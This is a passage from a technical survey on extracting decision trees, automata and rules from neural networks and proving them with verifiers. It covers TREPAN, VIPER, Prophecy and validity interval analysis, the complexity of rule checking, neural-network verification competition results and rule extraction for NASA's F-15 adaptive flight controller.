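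$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is the share of exceptions it tolerates and *z* depends on the confidence required (1.645 for 95%). With *ε* at 0.05, as in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, *m* is 52. The leaf may then still hide a different answer for up to one input in twenty. A limit on the size of the tree also applies: 15 tests in the original paper and 31 in Craven's thesis.

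### Results on six problems

The thesis covers the four problems in the original paper and two more. The six problems are recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, diagnosing heart disease, deciding which syllables of English words carry the stress, recognising promoters, diagnosing faults on telephone lines, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. For the telephone faults, TREPAN described the combined answer of 20 networks. The "ordinary tree" is one that the standard program C4.5 grew from the correct labels, without a network.

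| Problem | Network accuracy | Ordinary tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
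| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

With the original settings, Craven and Shavlik measured a fidelity of 92.4% for protein coding, 94.1% for heart disease, 85.7% for promoters and 95.9% for voting. The extracted trees had 9 to 12 tests and were at most three percentage points less accurate than the networks.

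TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the ordinary trees in every comparison, although Craven deliberately chose problems on which networks do better than trees. The promoter result is less encouraging for a reviewer, because the tree disagreed with the network on 10.9% of test inputs, while the network was wrong on only 9.4%. A reviewer who used that tree to look for the network's mistakes would find many that the tree made and the network did not.

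Small trees can also be hard to read. One of the protein-coding trees has only two tests. The first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold. These include the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, which a biologist would recognise as the signals that end a protein. The second requires at least 14 of 28 conditions, and it would take about 40 million plain "and" rules to write out.

### VIPER and control networks

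A control network is harder to copy because its outputs help determine its next inputs. Suppose a tree agrees with a Pong-playing network in 99% of the situations that arise when the network plays. Sooner or later the tree will make a different move, which may put the ball and paddle in a position that the network never gets into, where the tree has no examples to go by.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore collect examples from the tree's own games. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

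1. The network plays some games, and the program records each situation with the network's move.
2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays the next games. For every situation it reaches, the program records the move that the network would have made.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones and fits another tree. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then keeps the tree that performs best.

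An older algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each situation *s*, so that the tree concentrates on moves that matter:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*V*(*s*) is the expected reward if the network plays on from *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected reward if it makes move *a* first. If the ball is far away, the best move might be worth 10 and the worst 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move is worth 0, the weight is 10, and the program samples that situation a hundred times as often.

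On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) that scored a perfect 21, the same as the network. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The network takes screen images as input, whereas the tree takes positions and speeds that another program has extracted from those images.

The matching scores do not mean that the tree and the network make the same moves, and close agreement does not guarantee a good score. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial task that lasts *T* steps and has a best possible reward of *T*. A player that always goes left earns nothing, even though the share of situations in which it differs from the teacher shrinks as 1/*T*. A player that always goes right earns almost the full reward but ranks lower on fidelity, because its share of differing moves does not shrink.

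### What a proof about the tree covers

VIPER extracts decision trees from trained networks because trees are much easier to analyse. Bastani and colleagues tested it on a simplified Pong with one paddle and a ball that bounces off the other three walls. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and lasted the full 250 steps in each of 50 trial games. They then searched for a starting position from which the tree loses, using Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

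They found two repairs: adding a test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either one, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a set minimum.

The proof does not cover the network, because a proof about the tree applies to the network only if both make the same move in every situation that can arise. High fidelity is not enough, since one different move can lead the game into situations outside the proof. The network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, so the tree had a fault that the network lacked. The network may also have faults that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot know whether it would lose from other positions.

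To apply the proof to the network, someone would have to show that the tree and the network give the same answers throughout the region in question. This is possible for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a collection of decision trees into a single tree with exactly the same answers. The survey lists TREPAN among the empirical methods, which measure agreement only on samples.

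Another of the 2018 experiments shows that a tree with a proved property can come from a source other than the original network. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the property to prove was stability, meaning that the pole and cart settle at their target. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability, instead of from the network, and proved that this tree was stable near the target.

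The proofs are most useful if engineers use the tree instead of the network. They would not need to understand every branch, which helps because a tree that VIPER extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through such deep trees themselves. Ringer and Tokic (2026) try to shorten extracted trees for this reason in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*.

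### State machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A finite-state machine also processes one symbol at a time but has a limited number of separate states. A machine that checks email addresses might have one state for "no @ so far" and another for "one @", with a table showing the next state for each current state and symbol.

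In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata with L*, a 1987 algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given sequence is acceptable, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which sequence the two differ. There is no practical way to answer the second question exactly, so they approximate the answer.

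The program sorts the network's hidden states into a few coarse groups, which form a second, rough machine. It then looks for sequences on which this machine and the one proposed by L* disagree, and runs the network on each to find which is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, L* uses the sequence as a counterexample to improve it. If the rough machine is wrong, the program splits one of its groups and continues. Because this step uses hidden states, the method is only partly pedagogical. Even if the two machines end up the same, both may differ from the network.

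One of the networks learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. The search found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the extraction failed to describe the network, because the last complete machine had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data.

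Extraction went better for networks that check whether brackets balance. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training examples, but they handled brackets correctly only up to eight levels deep, while the training examples went up to eleven. Evidently, few training examples exposed this limit.

### How fidelity depends on the test inputs

Fidelity is an average over the inputs the tester uses, so the same rules can get almost any score. The four-input unit fires when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on. An extraction program might find the rules "*a* and *b*" and "*a* and *c*" but miss "*b* and *c*". The two extracted rules differ from the unit only when *b* and *c* are on and *a* is off, which happens in 2 of the 16 possible inputs.

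| Test inputs | Share with *b* and *c* on, *a* off | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations, equally often | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10,000 recorded inputs, 10 of them with this combination | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Recorded inputs that never include it | 0% | 100% |
| *a* always off; *b* and *c* each on half the time, independently | 25% | 75% |

If *a*, *b* and *c* are warning signals from three sensors, the last row could describe a day when the first sensor has failed. The unit would still raise the alarm when the other two sensors agree, but according to the rules it never would. A reviewer who trusted the 99.9% from normal operation would report a fault that the unit does not have. With a different network, the rules could instead leave out a dangerous response.

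TREPAN might avoid this error. If each signal is on half the time in the training data, drawing the values separately produces the missing combination in one query out of eight, even if it never occurs in the data. But separate draws also produce inputs that make no sense. On the telephone problem, where many of the inputs depend on each other, Craven got higher fidelity by leaving out the extra queries. Drawing all possible values equally often gave worse results there, and also on the heart disease and word stress problems. However, Craven measured fidelity on real examples, so matching the network on unusual inputs did not raise a tree's score. A safety reviewer has reason to test trees on both real and unusual inputs and report the scores separately.

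The cases where a tree disagrees with its network are as informative as the fidelity score. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controls lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, using data from periods when all the passengers were going down. The resulting tree had only four tests. Its fidelity was 89.4% for similar traffic, and it held up in conditions outside the extraction data, at 90.8% when some passengers were going up and 91.9% when upward traffic doubled. Nearly all the disagreements were in situations where the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were about equal, which makes the 89% score more reassuring than an unexplained 99% would be.

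A fidelity figure should therefore come with a description of where the test inputs came from and a list of the disagreements between the rules and the network, or at least a breakdown of where they occur. Some tools make this breakdown easy. For example, each leaf in the surrogate trees that *ReasonX* (2026) describes has its own fidelity, so a reviewer can see which rules to distrust.

### Copies of larger models

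Researchers now also use language models to do the querying. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 models that predict patients' outcomes, some with planted flaws, and wrote a formula to imitate each one. On average, its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (measured as log-odds), compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's formulas. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, at 92.3%, and the odds estimated by their formulas typically differed from the networks' own by a factor of about 1.3. The language model's formulas were also longer than the analyst's, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, so part of the gain in accuracy came with a loss of readability.

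A model that copies another model's answers may not copy its reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares open language models with the closed ones they are supposed to explain, and finds that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input. It recommends checking a copy at the level the explanation is about.

A language model that picks its words at random may make different decisions from the same information, which further complicates measuring a copy's fidelity. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore replays a language-model agent on the information it had before and counts how often it makes the same decision again. The fidelity of its deterministic copy is the copy's rate of agreement with the recorded decisions, divided by the agent's rate of agreement with them. If the agent repeats 80% of its decisions and the copy matches 76%, the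 score is 0.95. Both percentages are averages over the different kinds of decision, so a copy cannot score well just by always choosing the most common kind. The replay took place four days after the original run, through a service that does not fix the model's version, so the agent may have changed in between.

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model supervises another system, and a tree learns rules from the model's answers and takes over part of its job. When an answer contradicts a rule, the program splits the rule at the first feature that distinguishes the two cases. It relies on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If contradictions continue on a branch, the tree passes those cases back to the language model.

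## Proving that an extracted rule always holds

A rule can agree with the network on every test and still fail on an untested input. The email network in the previous section classified all 42,000 of its examples correctly, yet it accepted "25.net". Passing 10,000 random tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a rule fails on at most about 3 inputs in 10,000. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the network will receive in service.

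A proof has to cover all the inputs at once. Write *φ* for the rule's condition, *ψ* for its conclusion and *N*(*x*) for the network's output. The claim to prove is

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$$

A program that tries to prove that an extracted rule always holds may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time without finding either. Tests can also find a counterexample, but they prove the rule only if they cover every possible input, as the 16 combinations did for the four-input unit.

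### Following intervals through a network

The simplest way to prove a rule is to check a whole range of inputs in one calculation. The four-input unit has weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and −0.1 and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 3.5. To check the rule "if *a* and *b*, the unit fires", we set *a* and *b* to 1 and let *c* and *d* take any value from 0 to 1, including fractions. The sum is lowest when *c* is 0 and *d* is 1. Even then it is 4.0, which is above 3.5, so the rule holds for all of these infinitely many inputs.

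With only *a* set to 1, the sum lies between 2.0 and 6.0. The threshold falls inside this interval, so the interval decides nothing. (For a single unit, one can work out which input gives 2.0 and use it as a counterexample to "if *a*, the unit fires". In a network with several layers, the end of an interval may be a value that no input produces.)

In 1995 Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, applied this idea to whole networks under the name validity interval analysis. Each unit gets an interval for its activation, which is [0, 1] if nothing better is known. The program then narrows the intervals, one layer of weights at a time, in two phases:

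- **Forward:** it uses the intervals in one layer to find the lowest and highest sums that each unit in the next layer can receive.
- **Backward:** it uses the intervals in the later layer to find which activations in the earlier one are still possible.

The activation function is a curve, but it always rises, so an interval of activations corresponds to exactly one interval of sums. This leaves a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that such inequalities allow, gives the new bounds. The program repeats both phases, and the intervals never widen.

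To prove a rule, the program assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. If *a* and *b* are on and the unit does not fire, the sum must be at most 3.5, but the forward phase shows that it is at least 4.0. No input can satisfy both bounds, so the rule has no counterexample.

If only *a* is required to be on and the unit does not fire, there is no contradiction, but the backward phase still limits the other inputs. They must satisfy 2.0*b* + 1.9*c* − 0.1*d* ≤ 1.4, so *b* can be at most 0.75 and *c* at most about 0.79. If the inputs are yes/no, *b* and *c* must both be off, and a reviewer needs to look for counterexamples only among those cases.

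Thrun tried the method on a small network, with five hidden units, that predicts the position of the tip of a five-jointed robot arm. The aim was to find rules that specify which joint angles keep the tip from hitting the table. The program started each rule from one random position of the arm and widened the range allowed for each joint as long as it could still prove the rule. This removed eight of the ten limits in one rule. In its final form, the rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1% of all positions.

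Most rules covered far less. The first 10 together covered 30.2% of positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half on average, which does not fit these figures.) The uncovered positions lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is curved, so a finite number of boxes cannot match it exactly. This is also where a reviewer would most like to have a proof. A proof of "safe" shows only that the network predicts a position above the table, and the network only approximates the arm.

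### How intervals become too loose

Most of the networks that today's solvers handle use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Imagine two hidden units that both compute ReLU(*x*), and an output unit that subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) = 0$$

The output is always 0. But for *x* between 0 and 1, each hidden unit has the interval [0, 1], and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−1, 1]. This calculation includes the case where one hidden unit is 1 and the other is 0, which cannot happen because both receive the same *x*.

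Validity interval analysis also has this weakness, because it passes only intervals from one layer to the next. Thrun calls the result "overly careful". The method can fail to prove a true rule, but it never proves a false one. Over many layers, the intervals can become too loose to prove anything of interest.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. Two halves narrow the example's output to [−0.5, 0.5], and ten pieces narrow it to [−0.1, 0.1]. Another is to keep track of formulas as well as numbers. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, so the output is *x* − *x*, which is exactly 0. If a unit may be on or off, the solver can treat the two cases separately, since the unit is linear in each. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so modern solvers use branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bounds are too loose to decide the question.

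### Prophecy and rules about activations

Prophecy, a tool from a team at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, looks for rules whose conditions concern activations inside the network. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a procedure that first learns a rule from examples and then tries to prove it:

1. The program runs a dataset through the network and records the activations in one layer, usually near the output. It can record exact values or just whether each unit is on (above 0) or off.
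2. It labels each example with the behaviour of interest, such as "the network correctly answers 5".
3. It fits a decision tree that predicts these labels from the activations.
4. It keeps only the pure paths, those on which all the training examples have the same label. Each one becomes a rule.
5. It tests the rules on held-out data. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the rule's condition for which the conclusion is right, and recall is the share of all inputs with that label that the rule catches.
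6. For a given label, it takes the rule that covers the most training examples and passes it to Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

To prove a rule that predicts the digit 5, Marabou has to check it against each of the other nine digits. For 3, for example, it searches for an input that meets the rule's condition but that the network scores higher for 3 than for 5. Such an input is a counterexample, and if Marabou proves that none exists, the rule holds against 3.

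Prophecy searches only within limits set by the training examples that satisfy the rule. It finds the lowest and highest value of each input among those examples, and of each activation in the layer, and the proof holds only within these ranges. If a pixel in the corner of the image was black in all the examples, an image with a grey pixel there lies outside the proof, even if it satisfies the rule. The proof does cover a great many images that look nothing like a digit, because they fall within the limits.

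When the first attempt fails, Prophecy tries again on a smaller region. It fixes the layer's activations at their values for a single image, and if that also fails, it fixes the inputs too. The last attempt is bound to succeed because it covers only that image, whose answer is already known. A reviewer who receives a "proved" rule therefore needs to know which attempt produced the proof.

### Two rules for handwritten digits

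Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 at the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule had 100% precision on held-out images and covered 78% of the 5s that the network recognised.

This proof is less impressive than it sounds. The rule concerns a layer of ten units, which appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. One condition requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, and others keep the scores for eight of the other digits below 1,800, so the conditions already guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight. The solver has much to prove only for 9, whose score may go up to 2,664.

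A rule for the digit 2 was a harder test because it depends on which units are on or off in the 32-unit layer before the scores. In a 20-minute run, Marabou ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The timeouts don't show whether the network can confuse a 2 with those three digits inside the region. A partial proof can still be useful if only some confusions are dangerous.

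About 5% of the held-out images that met this rule's condition either did not show a 2 or were not classified as one. Even a complete proof would not have ruled out all of these cases. Marabou can prove that the network outputs 2 throughout a region, but not that every image there shows a 2, because nobody has a formula for what a 2 looks like.

### Uses for rules about activations

A rule about a middle layer can divide a difficult proof into two easier ones. To prove that condition A leads to output B, a solver can show that A always produces a certain pattern of activations in that layer, and that this pattern always produces B. Gopinath and colleagues used this approach on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks receive the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft and advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Once a solver has proved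 that a pattern implies an output, the pattern can be reused in other proofs about that output.

A rule can also yield a guaranteed explanation of a single answer. The program takes one input, lets its values vary one at a time, and keeps a value fixed only if the solver can no longer prove that the rule applies without it. The values that stay fixed are enough to guarantee the answer.

The rules can also be used without a proof. Prophecy can monitor a network in service by comparing the activations for each new input with rules learned from correct and incorrect answers, then marking the output as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A related tool, AntidoteRT, checks for activation patterns typical of inputs that trigger a backdoor, a response that somebody planted in the training data. NNrepair uses the rules as a target when it changes suspicious weights. Testers can also check how many of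 the rules a set of test inputs exercises.

### The CLIP trial and chance rules

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a far larger model that matches images with captions. CLIP had correctly labelled 98.1% of 5,173 photographs as cars or trucks. To find rules for when it is right and when it is wrong, the team used 97 photographs that it got wrong and 400 that it got right. They recorded 263,168 activations from a single layer for each photograph.

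The rule for correct answers has six conditions and the rule for wrong answers has three. Both necessarily had 100% precision on the training images, because Prophecy throws away every path with an exception in the training data. On test images, precision fell to 67% for correct answers and 36% for wrong ones.

Guessing would have done about as well as these rules, although Gopinath and colleagues see "potential" in them. The reported percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test images, or 67%. The first rule picked out 103 images, and CLIP was right on 69 of them, which is also 67%, so a random choice of 103 would contain the same number on average. The second rule picked out 11 images, and CLIP was wrong on 4 of them, while a random choice of 11 would contain between 3 and 4 errors on average.

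With so few images and so many activations, some activations will separate right from wrong by luck. Suppose that ten right and ten wrong answers reach a branch of the tree, and that every activation is a meaningless random number. One activation separates the two groups perfectly if all ten wrong answers have the lowest values or all ten have the highest. There are 184,756 ways to arrange the two groups in order, and two of them do this. The expected number of perfect separators is therefore

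$$263{,}168 \times \frac{2}{184{,}756} \approx 2.8$$

Real activations depend on each other, so they give fewer independent chances than this assumes. But the tree needs only one lucky activation at each step, and can combine several imperfect ones.

In a second experiment, the team looked for separate rules for cars and trucks. Precision for the correctly labelled images was about 59%, lower than in the first experiment but well above the 34% expected from guessing. However, these rules also had to distinguish cars from trucks, which is probably much easier than spotting CLIP's mistakes. The two rules for mistakes picked out a total of 12 test images and were correct for 4. There would be little point in using a solver to try to prove any of these rules, since test images already contradict them.

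### Why some rules are hard to check

Probably no algorithm can check every rule quickly. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. (Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun had made one 30 years before.)

A problem is in co-NP if a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm any "no" answer. Here the evidence lists which units are on or off at the counterexample and which of the rule's inequalities hold there. Once these are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and a program can find a matching input in reasonable time. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. A fast method for checking all rules would therefore solve every problem in that class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt such a method exists.

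Wurm's proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with three parts, and the puzzle is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The translation uses a function *f* that cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which a few ReLU units can compute:

1. Each variable *x* becomes an input between 0 and 1. One unit computes *f*(2*x* − 1) to represent "*x* is true", and another computes *f*(1 − 2*x*) to represent "*x* is false". At most one of them is above 0.
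2. For each clause, a unit adds the three values it mentions and applies *f*. The result is 0 if all three are 0 and can never exceed 1.
3. If there are *q* clauses, the output unit adds up their values, subtracts *q* − 1 and applies ReLU. The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For a formula with the clauses "*x* or *y* or *z*" and "not *x* or *y* or not *z*", setting *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and *z* = 0 gives both clauses the value 1. The output is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the rule fails. If no choice of values satisfies a formula, at least one clause is 0 for every input, so the output is always 0 and the rule holds. The network needs only a few units for each variable and clause, so a fast rule checker could be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

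Checking a whole set of rules is no easier. A reviewer may want to know whether the rules contradict each other, as "if *x* is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if *x* is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" do at *x* = 0. They may also want to know whether the set is complete in the strict sense that it leaves only one possible output for each input. Wurm shows that both questions are co-NP-hard for rules built from ranges, weighted sums or M-of-N conditions.

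Strict completeness is also impossible for networks with numerical outputs. Wurm proves that a finite, consistent set of such rules can fix the output of a ReLU network everywhere only if the network gives the same output for every input. For example, the rule "if *x* is between 1 and 2, the output is between 2 and 4" is true of a network that doubles its input, but many other functions also obey it. Narrower ranges would exclude more of these functions, but never all of them. The coefficient network from NASA's flight controller has numerical outputs, so rules can bound them but cannot replace the network exactly. A classifier is different because it chooses from a fixed list of answers.

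Worst-case hardness means that probably no fast algorithm works on every network. A network built to encode a logic puzzle is a good candidate for a hard case, but a small controller may be much easier. Worst-case hardness doesn't predict how long a particular network will take, so the practical way to find out is to run the solvers on it.

### What solvers could handle in 2026

Developers of these solvers compare them every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines branch and bound with formulas that bound each unit's output.

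Solvers have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu networks. The competition uses 45 of these networks, each with 300 units, and 186 properties to check. When researchers first tried to check these properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

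The following table gives the best tool's results on ACAS Xu and five other sets of problems. Parameters are the weights and thresholds together.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
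| Digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generated images of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks for road images are the largest in the table, but only five numbers control each image, so the solver has far fewer dimensions to search. The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, though its inclusion does not mean that anyone can verify it.

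For photographs, the property to be proved is usually that the network's classification stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. For one set of networks trained to make such proofs possible, that amount was between 1 and 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 test cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Such a proof covers only images very close to one photograph. An extracted rule such as "if these units are on, the network classifies the image as a truck" may cover a much larger region and be correspondingly harder to prove.

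Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because their designers wanted them to be small enough to verify.

A proof is also only as reliable as the solver. Eight of the 13 competing tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and the last-placed tool 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many solvers also use exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its sums, so an input near a boundary can be a counterexample under one calculation but not the other.

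The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, so a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some of the test problems therefore have counterexamples that their designers planted. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want solvers to write out their proofs in full, so that a separate program can check them.

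## Comparing extracted rules with written requirements

A solver can prove that a rule holds for a network, but a reviewer has to judge whether the rule is acceptable by comparing it with a written requirement or with what experts know. A NASA-funded team tried this on the Intelligent Flight Control System, which NASA flew on a modified F-15 fighter from 1999.

### What the controller had to do

NASA wanted a controller that could land a damaged aircraft safely. Mackall and colleagues write that major flight control failures on at least 10 aircraft had killed more than 1,100 people over the previous 30 years. If an aileron sticks, the other control surfaces and the engines may still be enough to steer the aircraft, but it responds differently to each command. The controller has to learn the new responses within seconds.

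It describes the response with numbers called stability and control derivatives, which include the 26 coefficients from the first section. One of them, $C_{m\alpha}$, measures how much the force that pitches the nose up or down changes with the angle of attack. Four programs work on these numbers:

1. The pre-trained network supplies the values for an undamaged aircraft.
2. A parameter-identification program estimates the actual values from sensor readings and works out the differences.
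3. A second network, the dynamic cell structure, learns these differences and recalls them when similar conditions return.
4. The flight controller uses the corrected values to decide how to move the control surfaces.

The pre-trained network had a written specification. The sample that Mackall and colleagues print covers Mach numbers from 0.2 to 1.6 and altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet, and the software replaces any value outside these limits with the nearest permitted one. No error could exceed 15%, and the average error had to be below 5%. Such error limits are harder to write for the second network, because nobody knows the correct output for damage that has not happened yet.

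### A network that divides its inputs into cells

The second network is a self-organising map. Charles Jorgensen of NASA's Ames Research Center adapted it to the F-15 in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (1997). Each unit's weights are the coordinates of a point among the possible inputs. When an input arrives, the network finds the nearest unit. The inputs that share a nearest unit form a cell, much as a town can be divided into areas by which school is closest.

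During learning, the nearest unit moves towards each new input:

$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\,(v - w)$$

Here *v* is the input, *w* is the unit's position and *ε* is the fraction of the distance to the input that the unit moves. If the unit is at Mach 0.76, the input is at Mach 0.80 and *ε* is 0.1, the unit moves to Mach 0.764. Its neighbours also move, by a fraction set separately.

For each input, the network links the two nearest units, making them neighbours. It sets the link's strength to 1 and weakens links that new inputs do not renew. If each input multiplies an unused link's strength by 0.9 and the cut-off is 0.5, the link disappears after seven inputs. The network can also add units, so its final layout depends on the inputs it has received.

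### One rule for each cell

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, described a simple way to turn these cells into rules:

1. Train the network and record the nearest unit for each training input.
2. Group the inputs that have the same nearest unit.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input variable in the group. These become the rule's conditions.
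4. Write the conclusion as a category or, if the outputs are numbers, as a range for each output.

If a group contains the Mach numbers 0.74, 0.75 and 0.77, its rule starts "if the Mach number is between 0.74 and 0.77". The rule also includes a range for each of the other variables, and it applies only when every variable is within its range.

The team trained five networks, one for each group of derivatives, on data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. The table shows the three rules they published for pitching, with rounded values. The last column gives the limits from the pre-trained network's sample specification.

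| Quantity | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Written limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If* Mach number | 0.739 to 0.774 | 0.774 to 0.789 | 0.785 to 0.818 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| *and* altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| *and* angle of attack (degrees) | 2.15 to 2.46 | 1.83 to 2.14 | 1.25 to 1.83 | −4 to 20 |
| *and* sideslip (degrees) | −0.08 to 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.65 | −10 to 10 |
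| *then* effect of angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 | |
| *and* effect of canards | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 | |
| *and* effects of stabilators and pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

(Canards are small wings ahead of the main wing. Stabilators are the movable surfaces at the tail.)

Darrah and colleagues compared their rules with the project's own requirements specification and interface document. A reviewer can easily do this check by hand, looking for any condition that extends beyond the permitted range. The three rules above pass easily against the limits in the table, but even the largest of the three boxes fills less than a millionth of the space inside those limits. From cell 1 to cell 3, the speed rises while the altitude and angle of attack fall, as they might during a few seconds of a shallow dive.

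### Faults that the rules might reveal

Darrah and colleagues give an example of a fault that this check could catch, which is a bad starting point for the units. If the first two units start with all their values at zero, the cells around them may extend outside the flight envelope, which includes neither Mach 0 nor an altitude of zero. A reviewer would then see a rule whose range includes zero, and investigate.

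But the algorithm as printed might miss this fault. It takes the limits of each rule from the recorded inputs, so a rule for Mach numbers near zero can appear only if the training data contain such numbers. A unit left at zero might match no training inputs and so produce no rule. Comparing the units' positions with the written limits as well would be safer, and it requires no extra work because the algorithm already uses those positions.

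Neighbouring rules can also reveal abrupt changes. If a derivative jumps as the aircraft crosses from one cell to the next, the controller may suddenly change its commands. In the table, the effect of the canards rises steadily and the three ranges almost meet, as a designer would hope. The effect of angle of attack rises and then falls. Its ranges meet or nearly meet, so the change may be smooth, but the rules are also consistent with a drop from 0.478 to 0.274 at the border between cells 2 and 3. A tester could check this by running the network on closely spaced inputs across that border.

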